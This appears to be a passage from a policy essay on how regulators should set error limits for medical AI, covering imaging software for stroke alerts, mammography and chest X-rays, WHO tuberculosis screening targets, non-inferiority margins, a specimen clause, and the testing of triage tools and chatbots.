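Most imaging software gives each scan a score and flags it as suspicious above a set threshold, which determines the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Louis Lind Plesner, a researcher in Copenhagen, told the Radiological Society of North America that earlier work had shown AI could rule out disease on chest X-rays but not where to put the threshold. His group tried several. When the software flagged 98 per cent of the X-rays with a notable finding, it cleared 52.7 per cent of the others. At 99 per cent sensitivity it cleared 47.1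 per cent. Raising sensitivity to 99.9 per cent reduced that to 24.5 per cent, eliminating almost half of the work the software could save.

The error limit should apply to the unfavourable end of a study's confidence interval, which is the range of true values that fit its data reasonably well. If the limit applied to the best estimate, a small study could pass by chance where a large and careful one failed.

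Which error to limit depends on what happens to the scan next.

### Reordering a reading queue

A stroke alert is software that checks brain scans for a blocked artery and notifies the specialists who can remove the clot. In the United States, such products fall under a federal rule for "triage and notification" software, 21 CFR 892.2080. The software may tell clinicians that an urgent scan is waiting, but it may not point to a spot on the image or remove a case from the queue. Under the rule, ordinary care "remains the default option for all cases".

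The developer must show that the software provides "effective triage", for example by getting prioritised scans reviewed sooner. The test data must include enough cases from important groups, such as patients with related diseases or scans from different equipment, to estimate performance in each one. The label must report accuracy with its statistical uncertainty and warn of situations where the software may fail. The rule sets no minimum sensitivity or specificity, so a court could not use it to determine how many strokes an acceptable product may miss.

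The ban on removing cases limits the harm from a miss to a delay. But the rule's example of a good result covers only the scans that move up, not the ones that wait longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 brain scans are waiting and each takes five minutes to read. Two show a stroke from a blocked artery. The software flags eight scans, including one of the strokes, and these go to the front. The flagged stroke was 30th in line, so its wait falls from 145 minutes to 35 at most. The other stroke was 10th. If all eight flagged scans were behind it, it is now 18th, and its wait grows from 45 minutes to 85. The seven false alarms account for 35 of the 40 extra minutes.

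A standard for triage systems needs a minimum sensitivity, a maximum wait for flagged scans to be read, and a cap on the extra wait for the rest. The cap is easy to apply by moving an unflagged scan to the front of the queue once it has waited a set number of minutes.

Evidence for the limit should come from a controlled comparison. Stroke care gets faster for many reasons, such as a new staff rota, so a drop in one hospital's times after installation is weak evidence that the software helped. A better study would switch the alerts on at several hospitals in random order and compare the time from arrival to treatment, including patients whose strokes the software missed. Time to treatment is a better measure than the time until someone opens the scan, which is easier to collect, because an early reading doesn't help the patient if the treatment team isn't ready.

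### Acting as a second reader

Software that gives a second opinion can add nothing useful or add false alarms, but it can't delay or close a case. Older American mammography software shows how hard it is to tell from the software alone whether it will help. Jorstad cites one study in which it raised detection of small invasive cancers by 164 per cent, and others in which radiologists performed no better with it. It also added about 19 per cent to reading time. The error limit should therefore apply to the radiologist and the software working together.

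*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest study of this use, PRAIM, which took place at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and if either found it suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. Radiologists could choose for each mammogram whether to use a viewer with AI support. The viewer tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. For the most suspicious scans, it showed an alert only if the radiologist had called the scan clear, prompting them to look again.

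The study covered 461,818 women, and at least one radiologist used the AI viewer for 260,739 of them. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent (confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without. The researchers had required that detection be no more than 10 per cent lower with AI and recalls no more than 10 per cent higher, and the results met both conditions. The alert appeared on 2,233 scans. Radiologists changed their minds on 1,077, and 204 of those women had cancer. The researchers believe radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, although a second radiologist also had a chance to find them.

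PRAIM was not a randomised trial, and its recall result depends heavily on adjustment. Some radiologists used the AI viewer to read scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for harder ones, so the researchers had to change their analysis plan. In the raw figures, recalls were higher with AI, at 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Several sensitivity analyses support the adjusted result, but a drafter would be unwise to base a recall limit on it alone. The developer, Vara, which employed some of the study's authors, also updated the product ten times and its AI models three times during the study, so the results don't describe any single version that a hospital could buy.

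Detection is also a doubtful measure of benefit. Much of the increase came from ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer that is confined to the milk ducts and may never cause harm. Radiologists found 1.4 cases per 1,000 with AI and 0.8 without, and invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000. A limit based on detection would reward software for finding disease that never needed treatment.

### Replacing one of two readers

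Counting interval cancers avoids this problem, because software can't lower the count by finding harmless lesions. Interval cancers are those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. Some grew after the mammogram, so nobody could have seen them on it. A drafter who wants to remove a radiologist from the process should ask for the interval cancer count.

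ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, directly tested replacing one of two radiologists with software. Software plus one radiologist found 4 per cent more cancers than two radiologists did, with a confidence interval from 0 to 9 per cent, and led to 4 per cent fewer recalls. Eisemann and colleagues' summary of the study covers only detection and recall.

The MASAI trial, also Swedish, did measure interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports its final results. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, the software marked suspicious areas and sent mammograms with low and intermediate scores to one radiologist and those with the highest scores to two. It replaced the second reader for many of the women but never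 the first. Reading with AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers, 75 against 89. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reported that in women with extremely dense breasts, whose mammograms are hard to read, sensitivity was 71.1 per cent with AI and 60 per cent without.

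This is the best evidence for any of the four uses, but it supports only one arrangement in one programme. It does not show that a hospital could also drop the second reader for the highest-scoring mammograms.

An error limit should name the software version that met it, because an update can appear to clearly improve detection of the cancers radiologists already catch without improving detection of the ones they miss. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a Norwegian study, compared version 1.7 of a mammography system with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1. For interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, the share was 45.0 per cent with the old version and 44.5 with the new one.

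### Reporting normal scans alone

Autonomous reporting of normal scans could save the most work, but its misses are the most dangerous. The best-known product, ChestLink from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is certified in Europe to report chest X-rays that show no abnormality. A clinic in Kaunas uses it for routine check-ups of employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. British law still forbids autonomous reporting because a human operator must sign off every report (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026, *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*).

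Sonam Vadera of University Hospital Birmingham and colleagues compared ChestLink's output with 82,761 chest X-ray reports, which a language-processing tool had sorted into normal and abnormal, according to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*. The software cleared 9,821 X-rays, about a quarter of the number that clinicians had called normal. It disagreed with the clinicians on 426, and 15 of those disagreements were clinically significant, AuntMinnie reported.

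Those 15 misses are 0.15 per cent of the scans that the software cleared but only 0.02 per cent of all the scans in the study. A standard should use the first figure, since a patient whose X-ray the software clears wants to know how often such a clearance is wrong. We can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 2.4 per 1,000 cleared scans, so the data would support a limit of 3 per 1,000 but not 2. The study judged the software against the clinicians' reports, so the count leaves out any disease that both missed.

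*AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial, in which software reads scans as they arrive but clinicians do not act on its output. The software cleared 20 per cent of the X-rays. Experts reviewed the disagreements, excluded 412 caused by errors in the automatic labelling of reports, and found 31 clinically significant misses, an estimated rate of 0.05 per cent. If that rate is for all the X-rays, the rate among cleared X-rays is five times higher, or 2.5 per 1,000, which is uncomfortably close to a limit of 3 per 1,000.

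The seriousness of the misses matters as well as their number. When Plesner's group set their software to the same sensitivity as radiologists' reports, 87.2 per cent, its critical misses were 2.2 per cent, compared with 1.1 per cent for the radiologists. A limit that only required the software to match the radiologists' sensitivity would have allowed twice as many critical misses. The software needed a sensitivity of about 95 per cent to bring its critical misses down to the radiologists' level. The standard should list the findings that count as critical and set a separate, lower limit for missing them.

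A standard also has to define "normal", which the profession has not done. An X-ray that is normal for an old man with chronic lung disease would be worrying in a healthy woman of 25. Oxipit reports that in a Finnish study of 9,579 X-rays, the original radiologists called 4,451 normal, but a later consensus reading put the number at 4,644. A patient with a normal X-ray may also still need more tests. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan. A safe standard would let the software report that it found no abnormality on the image, but not that the patient needs no further tests.

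There is less evidence for this use in mammography. The PRAIM researchers calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the 56.7 per cent of mammograms that the software tagged as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI. But radiologists had found 45 cancers among those 262,055 scans, and the researchers did not yet have the interval cancer figures that would show how many more cancers the scans contained.

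Once radiologists stop reading the cleared scans, the usual comparisons between readers no longer reveal mistakes. Nash and colleagues suggest having radiologists read a random sample of these scans. The sample needs to be large, because an operator that checks 1,000 cleared scans and finds no significant miss can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate of significant misses is below about 3 per 1,000.

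### WHO's targets for tuberculosis software

The World Health Organization (WHO) went further than the American rule by publishing numbers. Many countries with a lot of tuberculosis have few radiologists, and WHO (2021) recommended that software may replace human readers of chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over. WHO made the recommendation conditional and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. People whose X-rays look suspicious go on to a laboratory test, so the software is used to rule out tuberculosis, not to diagnose it.

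WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets goals for any screening test, including such software:

| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity / specificity | Optimal sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate enough to use alone | 90% / 80% | 95% / 95% |
| First of two screening tests | 90% / 60% | 95% / 85% |
| Cheap test for hard-to-reach areas | 60% / 98% | 70% / 98% |

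WHO based its targets on two goals for a screening programme. Screening and laboratory testing together should find at least 60 per cent of cases, and about 5 per cent of the people sent for laboratory tests should have the disease. Among 1,000 people, 10 of whom have tuberculosis, a test that meets the minimum for use alone flags 9 of the 10, along with 198 of the 990 healthy people. About 4 per cent of those it flags are ill, close to the goal. If only 2 or 3 people in 1,000 have the disease, the same test would send the laboratory many more healthy people for each case it finds, which is why the optimal figures are so much stricter. WHO accepts a test that misses 40 per cent of cases if it reaches people who would otherwise not be tested, though in WHO's own modelling, screening with such a test finds only about half of cases. The targets are a guide for developers and are "indicative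 rather than absolute", so a drafter who wants them to be binding has to state that in the standard.

Software that does well in an evaluation may still miss such a target in use. Scott (2025) evaluated chest X-ray software in community screening, where teams look for tuberculosis among people who have not sought care. The software fell short of WHO's earlier target of 90 per cent sensitivity and 70 per cent specificity. The likely reason is that people in screening programmes tend to have earlier disease than patients who come to a clinic. WHO had warned in its *Summary of the evidence and rationale* that the software might be less accurate in screening for this reason. Scott's results fit this explanation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the software scored 0.79 in people without symptoms and 0.85 in people with them. It scored 0.76 in people with HIV and 0.85 in those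 without it.

That scale summarises performance at every threshold, so changing the threshold would not have closed the gaps. Using the software to decide who got a laboratory test still cut the cost of each case found and treated by 20 to 53 per cent compared with testing everyone, but the programme also found fewer cases. The health service should decide whether to accept that trade-off, and a published target at least makes it visible.

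Choosing the right threshold for each place helps with some differences. WHO's reviewers found that the same product at the same threshold performed quite differently across settings, so WHO calls it "essential" to calibrate the threshold for each product, setting and population. A new version of a product can also need a new threshold. Researchers in a South African screening programme compared three versions of one product, CAD4TB, and found that they were about equally accurate, but their best thresholds were 40, 47 and 20 on a scale of 100. A clinic that installed the newest version and kept the old threshold of 47 would have sent far fewer people for testing, possibly without anyone noticing.

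The error limit should specify sensitivity and specificity, not a score. The operator can choose the local threshold only within that limit, because a clinic short of laboratory tests will be tempted to raise the threshold until the queue for testing is manageable.

WHO also limits its recommendation to digital X-rays taken from the front or back of the chest. The recommendation does not cover side or oblique views, and WHO does not know whether it holds for X-rays on film. Software will usually produce a score for these images anyway, so a standard should require the system to reject them.

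### What a 20 per cent margin permits

Researchers run non-inferiority trials because no study can prove that a system is exactly as good as the radiologists it replaces. These trials test whether the new method is worse than the old one by more than a set amount, called the margin. The MASAI trial used a margin of 20 per cent for interval cancers.

Suppose that screening by two radiologists without AI is followed by 180 interval cancers per 100,000 women, a little more than in MASAI. The 20 per cent margin permits up to 36 more, or 216 in all. The system passes if the upper end of the confidence interval for its rate is below 216.

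A system that passes will not necessarily cause 36 extra cancers to go unfound. If its true rate were exactly 216, it would pass only about one trial in 40, but a pass leaves open the possibility that the rate is nearly that high. In MASAI, the best estimate was 21 fewer interval cancers per 100,000 women with AI, with a confidence interval from about 62 fewer to 32 more. The limit, at MASAI's own rates, was 35 more, so the trial passed narrowly. It would have failed with a margin of 10 per cent.

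A narrower margin requires a bigger trial. If the system and the radiologists are equally good, cutting the margin from 20 to 10 per cent takes nearly four times as many women. A trial like MASAI would need close to 400,000.

Margins can also compound when systems are replaced. If each new system only has to come within 20 per cent of the last one, three successive replacements could raise the rate from 180 per 100,000 to 311, even though each passed its trial. Every new system should therefore be compared with two radiologists working without AI. A drafter can also require the best estimate of the system's rate to be no worse than the radiologists' rate. MASAI met both conditions. The second condition keeps to the principle that a system should at least match ordinary care, because the margin then allows only for uncertainty.

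### Who should choose the margin

The MASAI researchers set their margin in the trial protocol, as is normal. Statisticians can work out how many women a trial needs for a given margin, and radiologists know what a late diagnosis does to a patient. Neither kind of expertise is enough to decide how many late diagnoses would be a fair exchange for 44 per cent less reading. The developer profits from a wide margin, and a hospital short of radiologists also benefits. The women who attend screening bear the risk, though they also gain if radiologists have more time for difficult cases.

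The public body that runs the screening programme should choose the margin, with patients among its voting members. It should publish the margin before anyone sees the results and express it as a number of people, because "36 more women per 100,000" is much easier to judge than "20 per cent". WHO's work on the tuberculosis targets is a reasonable model. More than 40 experts took part, including representatives of civil society, and all had to declare their financial interests. They used calculations of what different targets would achieve, required 80 per cent agreement in votes, and revised the draft after a month of public comment.

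One objection is that such a body will be too cautious. A patient representative may well ask why any extra missed cancers are acceptable, and if the body decides that none are, only a system that is demonstrably better than radiologists can pass. Delay also harms patients. Nash and colleagues cite an estimate that 330,000 X-rays in Britain have waited more than 30 days for a report. Where patients would otherwise wait a month, a wider margin may save lives. That is a good reason for the body to consider waiting times when it sets the margin, and to set different margins for different services, but not to leave the choice to the developer.

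### A specimen clause

The clause below covers software that replaces the second reader in breast screening. The bracketed figures are placeholders, and some come from the worked example.

The limit for subgroups has to be looser than the main limit. A group of 14,000 women would have only about 25 interval cancers at the rate in the example. Even if the radiologists' rate in that group were known exactly, 25 cases could only rule out a system rate more than about 50 per cent higher. For smaller groups, the clause still requires a second radiologist.

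> 1. Intended use. Version [number] of the system may replace the second of two radiologists in reading screening mammograms of women aged [50 to 69] who have no symptoms. At least one radiologist must read every mammogram, and two must read any that the system scores above [threshold].
> 2. Error limit. The developer must compare the system with two radiologists working without AI in a similar population. The estimated rate of interval cancers with the system must be no higher than the radiologists' rate, and the upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval must exceed the radiologists' rate by no more than [36] per 100,000 women. Recalls must be no more than [10] per cent higher than the radiologists'.
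> 3. Subgroups. The developer must report results separately by age, breast density, ethnic group and make of X-ray machine. In each group, the upper end of the confidence interval for the rate of interval cancers must be no more than [50] per cent above the radiologists' rate in that group. If a group is too small for this test, two radiologists must read its mammograms.
> 4. Images the system must reject. The system must not score a mammogram that lacks any of the four standard views, is too blurred to read, was scanned from film, or comes from a model of machine that was not included in the system's testing. It must also reject mammograms of women outside its intended use, and of women with breast implants unless its testing included them. It must send every rejected mammogram to two radiologists and give the reason.

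## Setting error limits for systems that sort patients by urgency

Triage decisions are harder to grade than mammogram readings, which can be checked with a biopsy. No test can show whether a woman with a bad headache should have gone to hospital at once or seen her doctor in the morning. Any limit on under-triage therefore depends on who decides how urgent each case was, and researchers have judged this inconsistently.

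Three kinds of product sort patients by urgency. Hospitals buy software that advises the nurse at the front desk of an emergency department. Symptom checkers and online triage forms question patients before they reach a clinician. People also ask general chatbots whether they need a doctor. The kind of evidence and the consequences of a mistake differ for each.

### Support for nurses in emergency departments

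Many American nurses sort arriving patients with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale. *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better* (Basu, 2026) describes an audit of the index that a Kaiser Permanente research network published in 2023. The auditors compared patients' assigned levels with the care they turned out to need, across 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments. Patients were rated too urgent in 28.9 per cent of visits and not urgent enough in 3.3 per cent. But of the patients who needed a life-saving intervention, only about two-thirds had been placed in the sickest group.

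A developer could claim to match nurses who under-triage 3 per cent of visits, or nurses who fail to recognise a third of the patients in greatest danger. The limit should count missed emergencies as a share of all emergencies, because a service can lower its rate per visit just by attracting more people with minor illnesses such as colds.

Software seems to rank patients better than conventional triage does. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) pooled four studies of adults in emergency departments and estimated an AUC of 0.874. This means that if you randomly pick one patient who becomes critically ill and one who does not, the software has an 87.4% chance of giving the first a higher risk score. In a new hospital, the AUC would probably fall between 0.80 and 0.92. Four studies allowed a direct comparison with another method,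 and the software's AUC was higher by 0.065 to 0.120.

Even when a system ranks patients well, the hospital still has to choose a threshold. The same researchers modelled 10,000 emergency visits and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses, with 45 to 120 extra false alarms. At worst, that is ten extra false alarms for each additional patient caught. Most departments would accept that, but the figures are projections based on assumed thresholds and an assumed frequency of critical illness, not counts of real patients.

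Taylor and colleagues studied a triage tool in use in American emergency departments. According to the summary in *From Advice to Action* (Cotte, Lourenço and colleagues, 2026), detection of critical illness rose from 78.8 to 83.1 per cent and patients got care faster. If 300 of every 10,000 visits involved critical illness (an invented share), that rise would mean detecting about 13 more patients, near the bottom of the modelled range. About one critically ill patient in six would still be missed. The research also has a commercial link, as Taylor co-authored *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation whose first author works for Danaher Diagnostics.

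Controlled evidence is scarce. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a review of 14 studies, includes no prospective or randomised trial, and its authors suspect that one near-perfect result came from a flaw in how the model was built. In *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, Boğa (2026) randomised 18,000 adults in Turkey among three triage systems. The odds of dying in the department were 61 per cent lower with AI support than with the Manchester Triage System, a widely used conventional scale. This result is hard to believe because the confidence interval is so narrow that, by a rough calculation, about 6 per cent of the 6,000 patients in the Manchester group must have died before leaving the department, an extraordinary death rate. A drafter shouldn't base a limit on this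 result until somebody has repeated it.

For this kind of tool, the error limit should apply to the nurse and the software together, as it does for a second reader of mammograms. Before installing the software, the hospital should measure how many emergencies its nurses miss, and the nurses should miss fewer when they use it.

### Symptom checkers and online triage

More patients now describe their symptoms online before anyone sees them. Patients in England sent 8.3 million online consultation requests in October 2025, up from 2.7 million two years earlier, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026).

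The National Health Service plans to put AI triage in its app. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times*, the tool is due to reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and to be available to every user of the app by April 2028. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* gives its name as My NHS GP. It adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then either directs the patient to a service, pharmacy or self-care, or passes the information to clinicians, who set the priority. For some patients, then, the tool may well be autonomous. Patients can still contact their practice in the usual ways. In support of the rollout, NHS England cites a trial at one Sussex practice in which 29 per cent fewer people queued on the phone and satisfaction held steady. Those are real benefits, but neither figure shows whether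 the tool wrongly sends patients with emergencies, such as heart attacks, to a pharmacy.

Alamoudi and colleagues searched for prospective studies of patient-facing triage in real primary care and found four. All four tested tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees, so the results may not apply to newer systems built on language models. Under-triage ranged from 2 to 17.2 per cent. The pooled share of safe decisions was 91 per cent, but the confidence interval, from 32 to 99.5 per cent, is too wide to be useful. None of the studies measured harm to patients or compared accuracy between groups, such as men and women or speakers of different languages.

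The study by Cotte and colleagues was larger and followed what patients did next. It took place at CUF, Portugal's biggest private healthcare network, whose app includes a symptom checker from Ada Health. Patients recorded what care they planned to seek, answered the system's questions, read its report and recorded their plan again. The app then offered them appointments. Three senior physicians who did not know the system's advice later judged what level of care each patient had needed.

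Among 382 patients without emergencies, 29.8 per cent had planned appropriate care and 64.4 per cent received it. Much of that gain may not be due to the system's advice. In the slightly smaller group who recorded a plan both before and after reading the report, the share planning appropriate care rose only from 30.0 to 35.3 per cent. The rest of the change came after the app had offered convenient bookings, and the researchers could not separate the effect of the bookings from that of the advice. They also had no control group, so some patients may have changed their minds as their symptoms changed.

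The study contains very little evidence about missed emergencies. The researchers told patients not to use the system in an emergency. Of the 96 patients who had planned to go to an emergency department and whose later behaviour was known, 37 went elsewhere or stayed at home. Physicians could judge 29 of these cases and decided that 27 had not needed emergency care. The other two patients, one with pneumonia and one with a suspected broken wrist, did need it. The system had correctly told both to go to an emergency department, but they went to ordinary appointments instead.

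### General chatbots

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Within two months, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of it. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 short case descriptions, and physicians used the guidelines of 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each one was. The researchers varied the details of each case in 16 ways, producing 960 responses. The chatbot under-triaged 52 per cent of the emergencies.

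ChatGPT also overestimated urgency, sending about 65 per cent of the non-urgent cases to a doctor, according to Digital Health Insights' *ChatGPT downplayed more than half of cases that required emergency care* (2026). In one case it described the signs of early respiratory failure correctly but then gave the wrong advice. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). But when symptoms were described as less serious, the odds of advice to seek less urgent care were nearly 12 times higher.

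The 52 per cent comes from only four cases. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that these were the only unambiguous emergencies among the 60 descriptions. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people who lack insulin. The chatbot was given 16 versions of each description, and 33 of its 64 responses were too low. Asthma accounted for 28 of those 33, so the chatbot under-triaged asthma 88 per cent of the time and ketoacidosis 16 per cent. Testing 16 versions of the same case also provides much weaker evidence than testing 16 different patients.

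ChatGPT Health was not available where Fraile Navarro and colleagues work, so they gave the original 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The original test had forbidden questions and required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, from "monitor at home" to "emergency department now". The researchers changed the wording and the form of the answer and left the medical facts alone. On the four emergencies, the results were:

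| Patient's description | Form of answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter, with explanation | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient would put it | Letter only | 21% |

In free text, the models typically told the patient with possible ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones immediately, to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't get any. Two of the six models, acting as judges, often scored that advice as "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours", which counted as a miss. Three in five free-text answers depended on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. The test ended before the patient could reply, as they would in a real conversation.

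This reply shows that 52 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but it doesn't show that chatbots are safe. The models did badly on the asthma case without measurements in every format, even when they had to choose a letter. A physician who checked the scoring thought that case might not be an emergency, since the patient could still speak in full sentences. The label may be wrong, or the six models may share the same weakness, and their agreement can't settle which. The researchers acknowledge that the models will soon be out of date, but the effect of the format should remain a concern for anyone who writes a test.

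### Decision models

One way to avoid ambiguous prose is to use a decision model, which answers a set question with a choice from a fixed list, a yes or no, or a number that other software can act on. *Decision Models* (2026) describes uses such as sending a support ticket to the right queue, which seems similar to triage. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), which calls them System 1 models, the best of them assigned the correct emergency level only 56 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for triage nurses. They were faster than models that write text, typically taking less than half a second per request rather than 5 to 30 seconds.

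Speed is a doubtful advantage if a triage system decides before it has enough information. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared a decision model called Jev with four general-purpose language models at 135 points in medical conversations. Jev's probabilities were the closest to the truth, but it ranked fourth of the five models at choosing the right action. The right action at 37 of the points was to ask for more information, and Jev identified 3 of these.

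Tests of such models can also mislead because they contain too many emergencies. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (November 2026), an audit that used 300 triage cases built from templates and divided equally among three classes, warns that users must adjust the thresholds to the real frequency of emergencies. For example, if a system has 95 per cent sensitivity and 85 per cent specificity, and a third of the test cases are emergencies, about 76 per cent of its alarms are correct. If 3 per cent of real patients have emergencies, only about 16 per cent are correct. Nurses who answer the alarms will soon notice that most are false, and may stop hurrying to respond.

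### Deciding what the right answer was

Researchers have judged triage systems against nurses, expert panels and what later happened to the patient. All three have serious weaknesses.

Agreement with a nurse is the easiest standard to measure. Alamoudi and colleagues describe a Finnish study in which Liu and colleagues compared a symptom checker with triage nurses in 877 cases. The checker assigned less urgency than the nurse in 17.2 per cent of them. The researchers still rated 97.6 per cent of the decisions as safe, because they counted a lower level as unsafe only if the nurse wanted urgent care and the checker recommended non-urgent care or self-care. Both figures are correct, but a developer will naturally advertise the second. Nurses' decisions are also an inconsistent standard, and a system that copied them perfectly would repeat their mistakes. *Unravelling emergency department triage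 in everyday practice*, an observational study of three Danish hospitals, found that staff negotiate urgency and that the organisation of the department affects the result.

An expert panel has more time and can work without knowing the system's advice. In the Portuguese study, all three physicians agreed in 89 per cent of cases. Panels agree less on borderline cases, which matter most for setting a threshold. The physician in Fraile Navarro's team looked again at 15 disputed answers and made a choice within the original test's accepted range in only 6.

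Outcomes are also an imperfect measure of whether triage advice was right. Judson and colleagues, in another study that Alamoudi's team reviewed, checked whether patients went to an emergency department within 48 hours. But 53 per cent of those the tool told to go did not, so part of what looks like over-triage may be patients ignoring good advice. Records also have gaps. CUF's patients often choose public hospitals for inpatient care because private admission requires a large deposit, and the researchers could not see those admissions. Even a complete record wouldn't always show whether the advice was right, because a man with crushing chest pain should go to hospital even if the cause proves to be indigestion.

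A standard should use outcomes to find possible misses and a panel of clinicians to judge them. The operator would search for every patient who was told to wait and then died, entered intensive care or had emergency surgery within, say, seven days. It would mix those cases with ordinary ones and give them to panel members who don't know the outcomes. The panel should see what each patient reported and be able to mark any question the system should have asked.

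### What one more caught emergency costs

Suppose 10,000 people contact a triage service and 300 have an emergency. The developer offers two thresholds for the same system. All the figures are invented.

| Sensitivity / specificity | Emergencies caught | Emergencies missed | Needless escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% / 85% | 285 | 15 | 1,455 |
| 99% / 60% | 297 | 3 | 3,880 |

The more cautious threshold catches 12 more emergencies and causes 2,425 more needless escalations, or about 202 for each extra emergency.

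Whether that is too many depends on what an escalation involves. If it means a five-minute call from a nurse, each extra emergency caught takes about 17 hours of nursing time, which a health service might reasonably spend to save a life. If it means sending an ambulance, 202 unnecessary journeys would leave other patients waiting for ambulances. The cautious setting also raises total escalations from 1,740 to 4,177. Unless the service hires more nurses, the 285 patients whom the less cautious setting would also have caught will wait in a much longer queue.

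A second check can make the cautious threshold practical. Suppose a nurse calls all 4,177 people flagged at that threshold, recognises 98 per cent of the emergencies and sends 10 per cent of the others to hospital. Then 291 of the 300 emergencies reach hospital and 9 are missed, while 388 people go needlessly. Using the less cautious threshold and sending everyone flagged straight to hospital would miss 15 emergencies and send 1,455 people needlessly. The calls take about 350 hours. This assumes the nurse asks new questions. If she only rereads the patient's form, she will tend to miss the same emergencies as the software.

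The example's 202 false alarms far exceed the one to ten that Ashour and colleagues' projection implies. Their scenario replaces one method of triage with a better one, while the example only loosens the threshold of a single system. A drafter should ask any developer who promises fewer misses whether they are offering a better method or only a looser threshold. As with tuberculosis software, the standard must set limits for both sensitivity and specificity at the same threshold, and the operator must not raise that threshold on a busy night.

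No nurse checks a general chatbot's advice before it reaches the patient. If the chatbot sends two in five people to hospital, users will soon stop following its advice. Its developer can still reduce unnecessary referrals by having it ask more questions before it answers.

### How many emergencies a test needs

A developer's report that its system missed no emergencies doesn't establish a low miss rate if the study included only a few. In the Canadian study that Alamoudi's team reviewed, Chan and colleagues found that a symptom checker recognised all 10 emergencies among the primary care patients. With only 10 cases, the true miss rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

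If a system misses none of 300 emergencies, the developer can claim with 95 per cent confidence only that its miss rate is below about 1 per cent. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the chance of catching all 300 would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. At any higher rate, the chance would be smaller. A single miss raises the number of emergencies needed for the same claim to about 470. To claim a miss rate below 0.1 per cent, the developer needs about 3,000 emergencies without a miss. At 3 emergencies per 100 contacts, that means following 100,000 people.

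A system also has to be much better than the limit to have a fair chance of passing. One with a true miss rate of 2 in 1,000 emergencies would get through 300 emergencies without a miss only about 55 per cent of the time. A drafter who allows no misses in a small trial will reject good systems by chance. It makes more sense to require a larger trial and allow a few misses.

Researchers must also look for missed emergencies among the people the system told to wait. At the first threshold in the example, 8,260 people are told to wait, and 15 of them have emergencies. In the Portuguese study, researchers learned what about half of the participants did next. If follow-up in the example found only half of the missed emergencies, even an honest developer would report a sensitivity of about 97 per cent instead of 95. The standard should count patients who cannot be traced and require the developer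 to show how the result would change if those patients had fared worse than the rest.

The 300 emergencies should be separate patients with a realistic mixture of conditions, and the report should give results for each common condition. An average would have hidden the difference between asthma and ketoacidosis in the ChatGPT Health test, and it could also hide differences between groups of patients. In the Kaiser audit, nurses under-triaged Black patients about 19 per cent more often than white patients, and software that learns from past triage decisions may learn to do the same. If the test uses written cases, it should let the system ask questions and receive scripted answers, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend, and should score the advice given at the end of the conversation.

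### Red-flag symptoms

A limit on the average miss rate still allows some obvious misses. For symptoms that nearly every clinician would treat as an emergency, the standard needs a fixed rule, much like the hard stops in Utah's prescribing pilot.

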